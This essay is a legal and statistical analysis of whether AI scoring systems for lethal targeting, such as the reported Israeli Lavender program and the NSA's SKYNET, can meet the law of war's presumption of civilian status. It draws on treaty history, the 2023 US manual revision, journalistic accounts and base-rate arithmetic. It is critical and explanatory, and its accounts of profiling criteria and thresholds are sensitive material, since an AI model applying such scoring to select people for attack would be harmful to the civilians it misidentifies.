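# Can probabilistic AI targeting satisfy the law of war's presumption of civilian status?

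## The rule that a person in doubt counts as a civilian

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, permits attacks on an enemy's fighters and forbids attacks on civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, a person counts as a civilian if an attacker cannot tell whether they are a fighter or a civilian. Lawyers call this the presumption of civilian status. Some militaries now use, or reportedly use, software that scores how likely a person is to be a militant, and lawyers disagree about whether an attack that begins with such a score can comply with the rule.

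In a hypothetical case, a man lives in a city that an armed group controls. He wears no uniform, changes phones often and belongs to a messaging group with two known fighters. A program compares these traits with those of known militants and gives him a score of 80 out of 100. The program proposes as a target anyone who scores above a cut-off, which the military has set at 75, so his name goes to an officer. Nobody has seen him with a weapon. If his status is in doubt, the officer must treat him as a civilian, and it is not obvious that a score of 80 removes the doubt.

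A program of this kind is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions while a human makes the decision. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the same treaty also requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful before attacking it.

### Lawful human targets

The law is simplest for members of a state's armed forces. The enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep, unless they are medical or religious personnel.

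Armed groups such as insurgent forces are a harder case, because lawyers disagree about which of their members an enemy may attack. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes this branch of law, published guidance saying that only people with a "continuous combat function", a lasting job of preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts, may be attacked at any time. It counts the group's other helpers as civilians. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, agree with many states and commentators that any member is a lawful target.

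The US Department of Defense takes the broad view in its Law of War Manual, the legal guide for all American forces. In *A Living Document*, Maddocks (2024) thinks the ICRC's test is too strict, since even a person who regularly builds bombs for a group may keep civilian protection unless the work serves a specific operation. But she worries more about the American list of signs of membership, which includes using the group's safehouses and travelling with its members to remote places. Where a group governs territory, residents may have little choice about using its facilities or routes. Several of the signs come from court cases about detention at Guantánamo Bay, and the law often allows the detention of people who may not lawfully be killed.

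If the man with the score of 80 keeps the group's accounts, he may well be a lawful target on the broad view, but he is a civilian on the ICRC's view. Better data about him would not settle the disagreement, which is over which people the program should identify.

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, meaning while they are committing specific hostile acts. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. Even when the act is clear, lawyers disagree about when participation begins and ends.

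An attacker can be unsure whether a person belongs to a group, what he does for it, or what he is doing now. The Protocol's wording fits doubt about membership best. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, notes that a civilian who takes part in hostilities is still a civilian. He was writing in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the American manual from Articles of War, a law blog at West Point. Strictly, then, doubt about a person's conduct is not doubt about whether he is a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss treat the two kinds of doubt as the same practical problem, and so does the ICRC, which describes a single standard of doubt for targeting decisions.

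### What the drafters left open

Article 50(1) provides: "In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian ..." It does not specify how much doubt is needed for the presumption to apply. The conference that negotiated the Protocol in Geneva between 1974 and 1977 rejected two proposals that would have given more detail on when the presumption ends.

Australia wanted a person presumed a civilian "until his status is otherwise established", but its text didn't say how firmly. Belgium and the United Kingdom came closer to a threshold. They wanted the presumption to last until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing that he is about to commit a hostile act". Because this test concerned an imminent act, it would have suited a sentry watching a stranger approach but given little help to a planner with a file on a man asleep at home.

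Delegates made one change to the draft, replacing "presumed" with "considered" to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about who is a prisoner of war. Lawyers still disagree about whether this changed the rule's meaning. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who took part in the conference and later wrote a commentary on the Protocol, held that "considered" simply means "presumed". Nasu and Watts (2023), in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, see a deliberate step away from courtroom language. They argue that a legal presumption brings burdens and standards of proof that soldiers cannot work with when they are in a hurry. The participants' commentary is better evidence of what the delegates meant. But neither reading yields a threshold, so the choice of word matters less than the long debate suggests.

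The early commentaries supply a minimum standard. Bothe and his co-authors wrote that attackers must act honestly on the information they have and not on "mere speculation", and Schmitt and Schauss found no opposition to that standard. Hardly anyone maintains that the slightest doubt bars an attack, which would contradict the way states have always fought. The law tolerates some doubt, although the treaty does not specify how much. An attack is therefore not unlawful merely because targeting software gives a score below 100.

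### Standards proposed since 1977

Britain came closest to specifying how much doubt triggers the rule. Its 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict presumes that a person is a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information available from all sources. The manual also repeats a qualification Britain made when it ratified the treaty in 1998, that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar reservation in 2001. Schmitt and Schauss observe that military circumstances therefore help determine whether a doubt is substantial enough to stop an attack.

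Expert restatements of the law have mostly referred to a reasonable attacker rather than set a level of doubt. The manual on air and missile warfare from HPCR, a Harvard research programme on humanitarian policy, asks what doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law for cyber operations, accepts the presumption for persons but calls the level of doubt that triggers it "unsettled". It adds that some doubt would not by itself make an attack a breach of the law.

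In its 2009 guidance the ICRC tied the standard to what an attacker can find out. The certainty required is whatever "can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", taking into account:

- the intelligence available to the person deciding;
- the urgency of the situation;
- the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

Norway's manual takes much the same approach. How much doubt is needed to stop an attack depends partly on the attack's importance and the consequences of not carrying it out.

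Some American standards sound firmer. Rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate, and a 2013 White House policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss class these standards as policy choices, which a government can drop, and not as evidence of what the law requires.

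None of these states or expert groups put a number on the doubt, although scholars have tried to grade or quantify it. A soldier who may be shot in the next few seconds cannot gather the evidence that a planner can gather in a week, so a single threshold would be either impossible for the soldier to meet or recklessly loose for the planner. The same reasoning allows the officer in the example less doubt, because nobody is shooting at him, he may have days to look further, and a mistake would kill a civilian. Troop safety and urgency are the usual grounds for accepting doubt, and they are weakest when a name comes from a list.

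### Custom, and states outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. Article 50(1) therefore binds them only if it is also customary law, meaning a rule that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The Protocol covers international armed conflicts. Nasu and Watts note that the written rules for wars between a state and an armed group contain no presumption of civilian status, so in those wars the presumption would have to come from custom.

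*Customary International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC's 2005 study, has no rule on doubt. Its commentary on the rule against attacking civilians covers the subject, citing the British and French reservations and concluding that an attacker must weigh the particular situation with care and have enough evidence to justify attacking. According to the commentary, "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious," and the same balanced approach "seems justified" in wars against armed groups. This favors the presumption but is much weaker than listing it as binding custom.

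Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* describes the rule as widely recognised custom that binds all states. The Tallinn experts agreed that the rule is customary as it applies to persons. Nasu and Watts argue that nobody has rigorously shown this. States keep their targeting practice secret, and when a party to the Protocol applies the presumption, an outsider can hardly tell whether it is following custom or the treaty.

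Their point about method is fair, but it doesn't undermine the ban on attacking on the basis of speculation, which even the Pentagon accepted while it denied the presumption. That ban seems to bind every state. It remains contested whether customary law also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian until the evidence reaches some further threshold. The most significant recent evidence on this question is the US government's change of position.

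### The American reversal

American objections to the presumption date back to at least 1985, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, rejected it in a memo because it gave extra protection to guerrillas who might want to pass as civilians. W. Hays Parks, for years the US Army's leading adviser on the law of war, complained that it put the whole burden on the attacker.

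The first edition of the Law of War Manual, in 2015, made this view official guidance. It stated that under customary law, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Its reasons were that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that it might encourage fighters to hide among civilians, which would put civilians in more danger. The same section ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

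Critics called the passage a plain error. Schmitt (2023), in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, describes a clarification that the Pentagon ignored in 2016. It would have presumed a person to be a civilian if the commander had hardly any grounds for thinking them an enemy, if the evidence on balance suggested they were a civilian, or if the commander was not fairly confident that the target was lawful. In March 2022 the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a congressional committee that she would review the text. She approved a new version on 11 July 2023, and the Pentagon released it on 31 July.

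Under the revised section, commanders now "must presume" that a person is protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that he or she is a lawful target. The section describes this presumption as the starting point for good-faith military judgement. Treating someone as a lawful target only because he is a man of military age, for example, would be speculative and insufficient. An attack may still go ahead despite some doubt if the commander decides in good faith on the available information and takes feasible precautions to verify the target. According to a footnote, courtroom rules of evidence should not be imported into these decisions.

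Krass (2023), in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, presented the presumption as a "legal duty" and stressed that commanders could still act quickly. She noted that the Manual gives the department's view, not necessarily that of the whole US government. Boothby points out that the Manual's drafters avoid saying outright that Article 50(1) is customary law and present their discussion as the department's view of customary law. He finds this caution understandable because American commanders had acted in good faith on the opposite position for years.

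The fullest defence of the revision came from Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the Army on the law of war. In *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023), he argued that it brings the United States into line with its closest allies and writes down what its forces already did. As evidence, he cited an Army and Marine Corps handbook that tells troops to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. In the second part of *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023), Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, pointed out that the sentence just before this instruction describes the two services as generally taking "a more restrictive view than required" by law, for operational and policy reasons. Cox has the stronger argument. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it and believe the law obliges them to, and the handbook shows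 that American troops followed this one but that their services did not think it was legally required.

Nasu and Watts object that the new text is too broad. The Protocol's rule applies only when there is doubt, but the Manual seems to require soldiers in every encounter to presume that everything around them is civilian until they learn otherwise. They ask whether a soldier may still aim a weapon or measure the range to a target before rebutting the presumption. Boothby agrees that the wording could mislead, though he supports the revision overall.

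Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, takes the worry about hesitation further in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023). He imagines a young sergeant leading her unit into a hostile town. She senses danger in a crowd, suppresses the instinct because she has been taught to presume that everyone is a civilian, and walks into an ambush. Poor training could plausibly lead to this, but the scenario is weaker as a reading of the text. The presumption protects people from attack, not from suspicion, and the quoted wording does not require the sergeant to lower her guard. The fear of ambush also does not apply to a planned strike on a named man, where hesitation mostly causes delay.

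In the first part of his commentary, Cox makes a different complaint, that the Manual requires commanders to overcome a presumption without telling them how much information they need to do so. He would start instead from the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, under which attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker knows that they are civilians. His complaint is sound, but the Statute is the wrong starting point because it determines when to punish an individual, while the presumption guides a decision before anyone fires. If knowledge were the test for both, an officer who never looked into a target's status would be the least likely to be found in violation. Cox concedes that an attack despite the presumption might count as a violation less serious than a war crime.

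Supporters of a presumption also object to the missing standard. Corn (2023), in *What's In a Presumption?*, argues that "good faith" leaves commanders so much discretion that it arguably cancels the presumption the Manual has just adopted. Lawless (2023), in *The Civilian Presumption's Durability*, sees the flexibility as an advantage, because a presumption can be harder or easier to displace depending on what the attacker is able to know.

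Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, compares the two versions and concludes that the evidence needed to attack someone seems to be the same under both. The old text presumed nothing about the person's status and the new one presumes the person is a civilian, but under either the commander needs information showing that the target is lawful. The change might still affect how people think, since someone who starts by presuming civilian status may notice contrary evidence more readily. Voss also points to passages that the department left unchanged, one of which can be read to mean that civilians in industries that sustain a war effort, such as oil refining, are taking a direct part in hostilities. If the Manual treats their jobs as grounds for attack, presuming that these workers are civilians does little to protect them.

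Voss's reading seems right, and it limits how much the reversal protects the man with the score of 80. An American officer must now presume he is a civilian, but the standard for overcoming that presumption is about as unclear as it was in 2015.

The 2023 text probably still stood in December 2026. As of 28 November, the twelve most recent posts under Just Security's *Law of War Manual* topic reported no new edition, but this is weak evidence because a blog's topic page is not an official record of Pentagon documents. The department's announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, now carries a banner marking it as part of a historical collection. The website labels old material this way, and the banner does not mean the manual has been withdrawn.

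The institutions around the Manual have changed more visibly than its text. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the military's programme for reducing civilian harm against the advice of senior officers. They also reported in August that a partial restoration was possible. In May, Hegseth had ordered a review of the military's legal services. He said its purpose was to support effective legal advice, but Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One (2026) that it looked like part of a power grab. These steps do not amend the Manual, but they affect the people an officer would rely on for advice about a doubtful target.

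## US signature strikes, Lavender and the targeting of people by profile

American forces were attacking people who fitted a profile years before journalists reported that Israel had software for scoring a whole population. In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who the people are but fires because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants. A "personality strike" targets a known individual, such as the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, whom a drone killed in Yemen in 2011.

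*One Hell of a Killing Machine* (Heller, 2012), a legal analysis of signature strikes, states that they made up most American drone attacks. It cites a Reuters report on the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8% of them were leaders or organisers whom the United States could have identified beforehand.

The US government kept its criteria secret, so much of what is public comes from officials who spoke to reporters. *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with three dozen of Obama's current and former advisers. Obama had approved signature strikes in Pakistan on training camps and on suspicious compounds in militant-controlled areas. Some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too lax, and joked that the agency took "three guys doing jumping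 jacks" for a terrorist training camp. Sceptics said that men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. Obama at first refused to allow such strikes in Yemen, but by 2012 the Pentagon could attack unnamed suspects there too, under criteria that officials described as tighter.

A signature could also build up over weeks. *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), a post on the geography blog Geographical Imaginations, describes analysts watching a "pattern of life" on continuous video, helped by algorithms that traced people's movements and contacts.

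### Which signatures are lawful

Heller set out his tests in a 2013 lecture, which the UCLA International Institute (2013) summarised. He counted at least 14 signatures and asked two questions about each strike. Does this behaviour make a person a lawful target? And did the attacker have enough evidence that the person was really engaged in it? His answers fell into three groups:

- Transporting weapons can be enough, and so can presence in a known al-Qaeda compound. Merely being armed is not, since nearly all men in Yemen are. A compound with mainly civilian uses is a target only while the group is using it for military purposes.
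- Three signatures are never enough: being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, "consorting" with known militants, and travelling in a truck with other armed men through territory that al-Qaeda controls.
- "Facilitating terrorist activity" depends on what the attacker means by it. Guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting would qualify, but recruitment, propaganda, financing, food and lodging would not.

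Signatures always fail when they are proxy features, traits that correlate with being a lawful target but do not make someone a lawful target. Drone footage may show beyond question that a man is about 25 and standing in a valley full of militants, but the attacker still has no legal ground for killing him. Better surveillance helps answer Heller's second question, whether the person fits the signature, but not his first, whether fitting it makes someone a lawful target.

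Lawyers who think any member of an armed group may be attacked would draw some of his lines differently, because a group's financier could be a member. They would find it harder to defend the signature based on age and place, since even the Pentagon's revised manual rules out relying on age alone.

Heller also doubted that American forces could often meet the evidence test. To show that someone belongs to an armed group, analysts usually have to follow him over time, using intercepted communications and informants. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, whom analysts seldom follow that closely, and the most disputed strikes took place where such sources were scarce, as in Pakistan's tribal areas. Heller questioned whether the United States required enough evidence to rebut the presumption of civilian status, but he could not settle the matter because the government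 classified both the signatures and the evidence.

### A rule for counting the dead

Becker and Shane also reported that the administration, in its casualty figures, in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death. This practice is easy to confuse with signature strikes. Heller himself presented it as the definition of "combatant" for signature strikes in *Signature Strikes* (2012), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. But the reported rule classified people after an attack and did not authorise anyone to fire at men of military age.

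The rule still matters to targeting because a military that records each unidentified dead man as a militant cannot tell from its own figures how often it kills the wrong people. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had said that a year of strikes killed no noncombatants, but three former senior intelligence officials told the reporters they did not believe the number could be so low. Another official said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

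The government denied the practice in May 2013. The White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* stated that military-age males may be non-combatants, and that it was "not the case" that all those near a target "are deemed to be combatants". This denial is narrow because it does not cover how officials had counted before, and it is compatible with treating such men as combatants by default unless intelligence showed otherwise in a particular case.

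Three years later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, gave a firmer answer. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) repeated the denial and added that its non-combatant total included people for whom there was too little evidence of combatant status, the opposite of the rule the New York Times had described. ODNI reported that 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. Non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. ODNI attributed the gap partly to its access to secret intelligence and partly to misinformation spread by militants. It published only totals, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' findings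 strike by strike.

Attacks on unidentified people continued after the denial. A court later forced the government to release the classified guidance behind the White House document, and NDTV reported that the guidance still contained criteria for such strikes.

### Lavender as its users described it

In a signature strike, the attacker observes people's behaviour without knowing their names. Lavender reportedly started with people whose identities were known. The Israeli military had names, phone numbers and home addresses for most people in Gaza, and the software estimated which of them were militants.

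The first detailed account was *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published jointly on 3 April. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had been directly involved with AI used to generate targets.

According to these officers, the army used to reserve the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it might bomb at home even with civilians nearby. Officers built the case against each commander individually. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. The category then covered tens of thousands of people, including junior members whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked.

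The Israeli army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program identified features these members shared, searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. Anyone rated above a cut-off became a potential target.

None of the officers listed all the features. The examples people usually quote, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a machine of this type but does not name Lavender.

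A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that on days when the team ran out of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but he said the total kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He seems to be describing two different adjustments. Lowering the threshold adds people the system rates as less likely to be operatives. Widening the definition of an operative adds people who may not be lawful targets, however highly the system rates them. B. said that when the definition was wider, the system marked police officers and civil defence workers.

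The training data had the same problem. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A civilian rescue worker could then get a high score because his phone records matched those of other rescue workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90% of the selections correct, and the army approved sweeping use of the lists. That leaves a list error of 10% of the people flagged. +972 Magazine is unclear about what the staff counted as correct. It describes the check at one point as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" but elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside the military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so many people were affiliated with it but had no military role.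 If the staff accepted any affiliation, more than 10% of the people flagged may have been civilians.

The officers said Lavender's mistakes included flagging militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said most errors happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

For junior suspects, the only remaining check before bombing was reportedly to confirm that the target was male, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, often just listening for a male voice. Whether or not it is lawful, this check cannot reveal that the program has wrongly flagged a man.

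Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in wartime a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person.

The 37,000 figure is the number of people Lavender marked, though accounts of the system often treat it as the number attacked. B. spoke of "thousands" killed, and the article gives no figure for strikes that began with a Lavender score. The officers also disagree about timing. The army is said to have approved sweeping use about two weeks into the war, but another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. There is better evidence of how the system worked than of how long the army used it this way.

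Gospel, another program, proposes buildings from which militants are said to operate. A third, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people already marked and alerted officers when those people entered their family homes. It did not assess whether someone was a militant, so it did not correct the error when Lavender had wrongly flagged a man. Officers did not always check in real time whether the target was still there, so a home could be bombed after he had left. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) criticises the data behind all four Israeli digital tools it examines.

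### The Israeli military's account

In a statement to The Guardian, which had seen the officers' accounts before publication, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. The IDF said that what the journalists called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack.

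According to the statement, the military's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Commanders must also assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. The military said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that this policy had not changed during the war. It said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

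It later told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on any recommendation.

The two accounts agree on more than the denials suggest. Both describe software that combines intelligence from many sources about suspected militants, and both say a person is involved between the software's output and a strike. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The phrase "not a list of confirmed military operatives" is also compatible with a list of 37,000 suspects.

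The officers and the military contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. The public evidence favours the officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. He said the military had used the system in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He did not call it Lavender, and the military might argue that its database is something else. But the lecture is hard to reconcile with a blanket denial that the military uses AI to identify operatives.

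The other main dispute is over what the analysts did. The military's statement mostly describes its rules, while the officers described practice in the first weeks of a war. The directives could have required an independent examination while some units only listened to a voice.

Only internal records could resolve this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, notes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims without access to the military's systems. Outsiders cannot find out what the cut-off was on a given day, how the checkers labelled their sample, how long analysts spent on each file, or how many names they rejected. The six officers' accounts may be true but describe only their own units.

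### Responses from the United Nations

Two days after the article appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply troubled by the reports and that life-and-death decisions affecting whole families should not be left to algorithms. Later that month, a group of UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts and do not speak for the UN, condemned the use of Gospel and Lavender. According to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, they linked the attacks to crimes against humanity and potential genocide.

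In November 2024 the UN committee that investigates Israeli practices in the occupied territories went further, saying that AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight, combined with heavy bombs, showed Israel's disregard for its duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. These statements show how seriously UN officials and experts took the reports, but they are not independent evidence of how Lavender worked, since none of these people had inspected it.

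### What the later evidence can show

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database of named fighters. As of May that year, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. On those figures, roughly five out of six of the dead were civilians. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* gives the same proportion and attributes it to Israeli military data.

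The 83% figure includes civilians killed alongside correctly identified targets, so it is not an error rate for Israeli targeting. If every strike killed a correctly identified fighter at home and five members of his family, five out of six of the dead would be civilians. The officers who described Lavender said the army at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, so most of the dead could be civilians even if Lavender were always right.

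The database would also miss fighters whom Israeli intelligence never identified, which would make the civilian share look too high. If analysts entered some men as fighters because Lavender had flagged them, the database would record Lavender's errors as successes, much as the reported American counting rule would have done. The total covers 19 months of ground fighting as well as air strikes. The figures are strong evidence that the war killed far more civilians than fighters, but they provide almost no information about how often Lavender was wrong.

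Schwarz, a sociologist writing in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, argues against focusing on errors, because even a flawless program could have led to close to indiscriminate destruction while giving an individual reason for each attack. The study draws on interviews with Israeli reserve officers and on public sources, and concentrates on the air campaign of 8 to 27 October 2023, when women and children under 17 made up 64% of the dead. Israeli procedures required a separate justification for each target, and software could supply one for thousands of people and buildings, each from different data. The military then treated them all alike by bombing them.

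The interviews also suggest that officers did not always rubber-stamp the scores. Several interviewees said that analysts distrusted the numbers and wanted a "human story" explaining why someone or something was a target. Developers sometimes won them over by showing that a respected colleague had already reviewed the case. One interviewee said that a senior officer had proposed sending the highest-scoring targets straight to the air force, but that the proposal failed. The interviewed officers had reason to present their work as careful, and much of what they described concerned buildings. Schwarz relies heavily on Abraham's reporting for Lavender itself, so the study does not independently confirm the 20-second check.

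The argument about scale is persuasive, and it shows a limit of the presumption of civilian status. Nobody doubts that a suspect's family are civilians, so their protection in an attack on him depends mainly on other rules, such as the ban on excessive civilian harm. Schwarz's further claim, that the military needed AI to make bombing on this scale seem legitimate to its own personnel, is harder to establish. The study concedes that nobody knows whether Israeli pilots would have refused to bomb places that no one had designated as targets.

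## Whether a probability score can remove legal doubt

### What the score measures

Lavender reportedly scored people by their resemblance to known militants. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of trait that such a system can use. The first is conduct that itself makes someone a lawful target, as carrying ammunition for an armed group may do. The second is a proxy, such as changing phones often, which helps only to the extent that people who do it tend to be militants.

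One proxy feature is usually weak evidence, but several together can be strong. In Wolf's illustration, 90% of the people who show all ten of a system's features are militants. Among people who show only nine, the figure drops to 80% or 75%, depending on which feature is missing. Other traits lower the probability. Being female, for example, might cut it from 90% to 0.1%.

The score of 80 in the earlier example could therefore mean that the man shows 80% of the features, or that he ranks above 80% of the population. It is a probability only if about 80% of the people with that score are militants, which someone has to check against known cases. Even then, it is only the probability that he fits the label used in the training data, and Lavender's label reportedly covered some civilians.

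Lowering the cut-off finds more militants but also flags more civilians. Wolf supposes that 99% of people who show every feature are militants, but that only half of all militants show every feature. A cut-off that flags only people who show every feature would then miss half of all militants, and 1 in 100 of those flagged would not be a militant. Wolf calls the 1 in 100 a "rate of false positives", but it is a list error, because it is a share of the people flagged.

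The average error rate for a whole list understates the doubt about people whose scores barely pass the cut-off. Suppose there are 10,000 militants, and a strict cut-off flags 5,000 of them and about 50 civilians. If a looser cut-off flags 8,000 militants and 2,000 civilians, civilians make up 20% of the whole list but nearly 40% of the newly added people.

Lavender reportedly flagged 37,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, which means it misidentified 3,700 people. Among some 2.3 million civilian residents, that is a false-positive rate of about 0.16%. A military could therefore truthfully say its software had cleared more than 99.8% of civilians, even though one in ten people on its list was a civilian. The 10% is the relevant figure for an officer deciding about a name on the list.

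The figure is also rough because the check covered several hundred people. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 7% to 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. Lowering the cut-off afterwards would make this estimate too low. Finding the suspect adds a separate risk of error. If the list is right about 90% of names, and the tracking software finds the right man 90% of the time, the chance that both are right is about 81%, assuming the two errors are unrelated.

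### SKYNET and the base rate

Even a tiny false-positive rate can produce a list made up almost entirely of errors. The clearest example is SKYNET, a program the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaked slides dated June 2012, which The Intercept published in *SKYNET* (2015).

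The NSA screened about 55 million "selectors" (phone identifiers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person can use several SIM cards, so this is not a count of people, though accounts of the program often report it as one. Analysts used call and location records to measure about 80 features, such as how much a phone travelled and how many calls it received. According to *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016), the program treated switching a phone off or swapping SIM cards as an attempt to evade surveillance.

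The analysts had seven identifiers belonging to known couriers with which to train the program. They left out one at a time, trained on the other six, and tested whether the program could pick out the missing one among 100,000 random Pakistani phones, whose users they assumed to be innocent. At a setting that missed half the couriers, a simple comparison with the average courier wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, cut this false alarm rate to 0.18% while still missing half the couriers. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the rate dropped to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000.

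At 0.18%, a search of 55 million identifiers wrongly flags 99,000. The slides do not give the true number of couriers, but suppose there were 1,000. The program would find 500 of them, so about 1 flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier. At the lower rate the proportion would be about 1 in 10. (A figure of 15,000 wrongly flagged people, which circulated in the press, applies the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the identifiers screened.)

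| System | Screened | False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged | Rightly flagged | List error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as reported | 2.3 million people | 0.16% | 3,700 | 33,300 | 10% |
| SKYNET, known couriers only | 55 million identifiers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 (assumed) | 99.5% |
| SKYNET, with added numbers | 55 million identifiers | 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 (assumed) | 90% |

Lavender and the first version of SKYNET have nearly the same false-positive rate, but the list errors are far apart because the base rates differ. On these figures, at least 1 Gaza resident in 70 was a militant, while only 1 identifier in 55,000 belonged to a courier. In general:

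list error = f × (1 − b) ÷ [f × (1 − b) + d × b]

Here b is the base rate, f is the false-positive rate and d is the share of lawful targets that the system finds. If f is 1% and d is 50%, the list error is about 7% in a district where one person in five is a fighter, and about 80% where one in 200 is. A military that tests its software in the first district therefore learns very little about the list error in the second.

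Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide does not show that his score was the highest overall. It lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who travels to meet militants could easily leave phone records like a courier's.

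The NSA's analysts were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring identifiers were already "tasked", meaning that the agency was monitoring them, when chance would have produced fewer than one. But being under surveillance does not make someone a courier, and the slides do not show whether the analysts had excluded numbers used in training. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". He seems right, if only because seven identifiers are far too few to show how the program would perform across a country.

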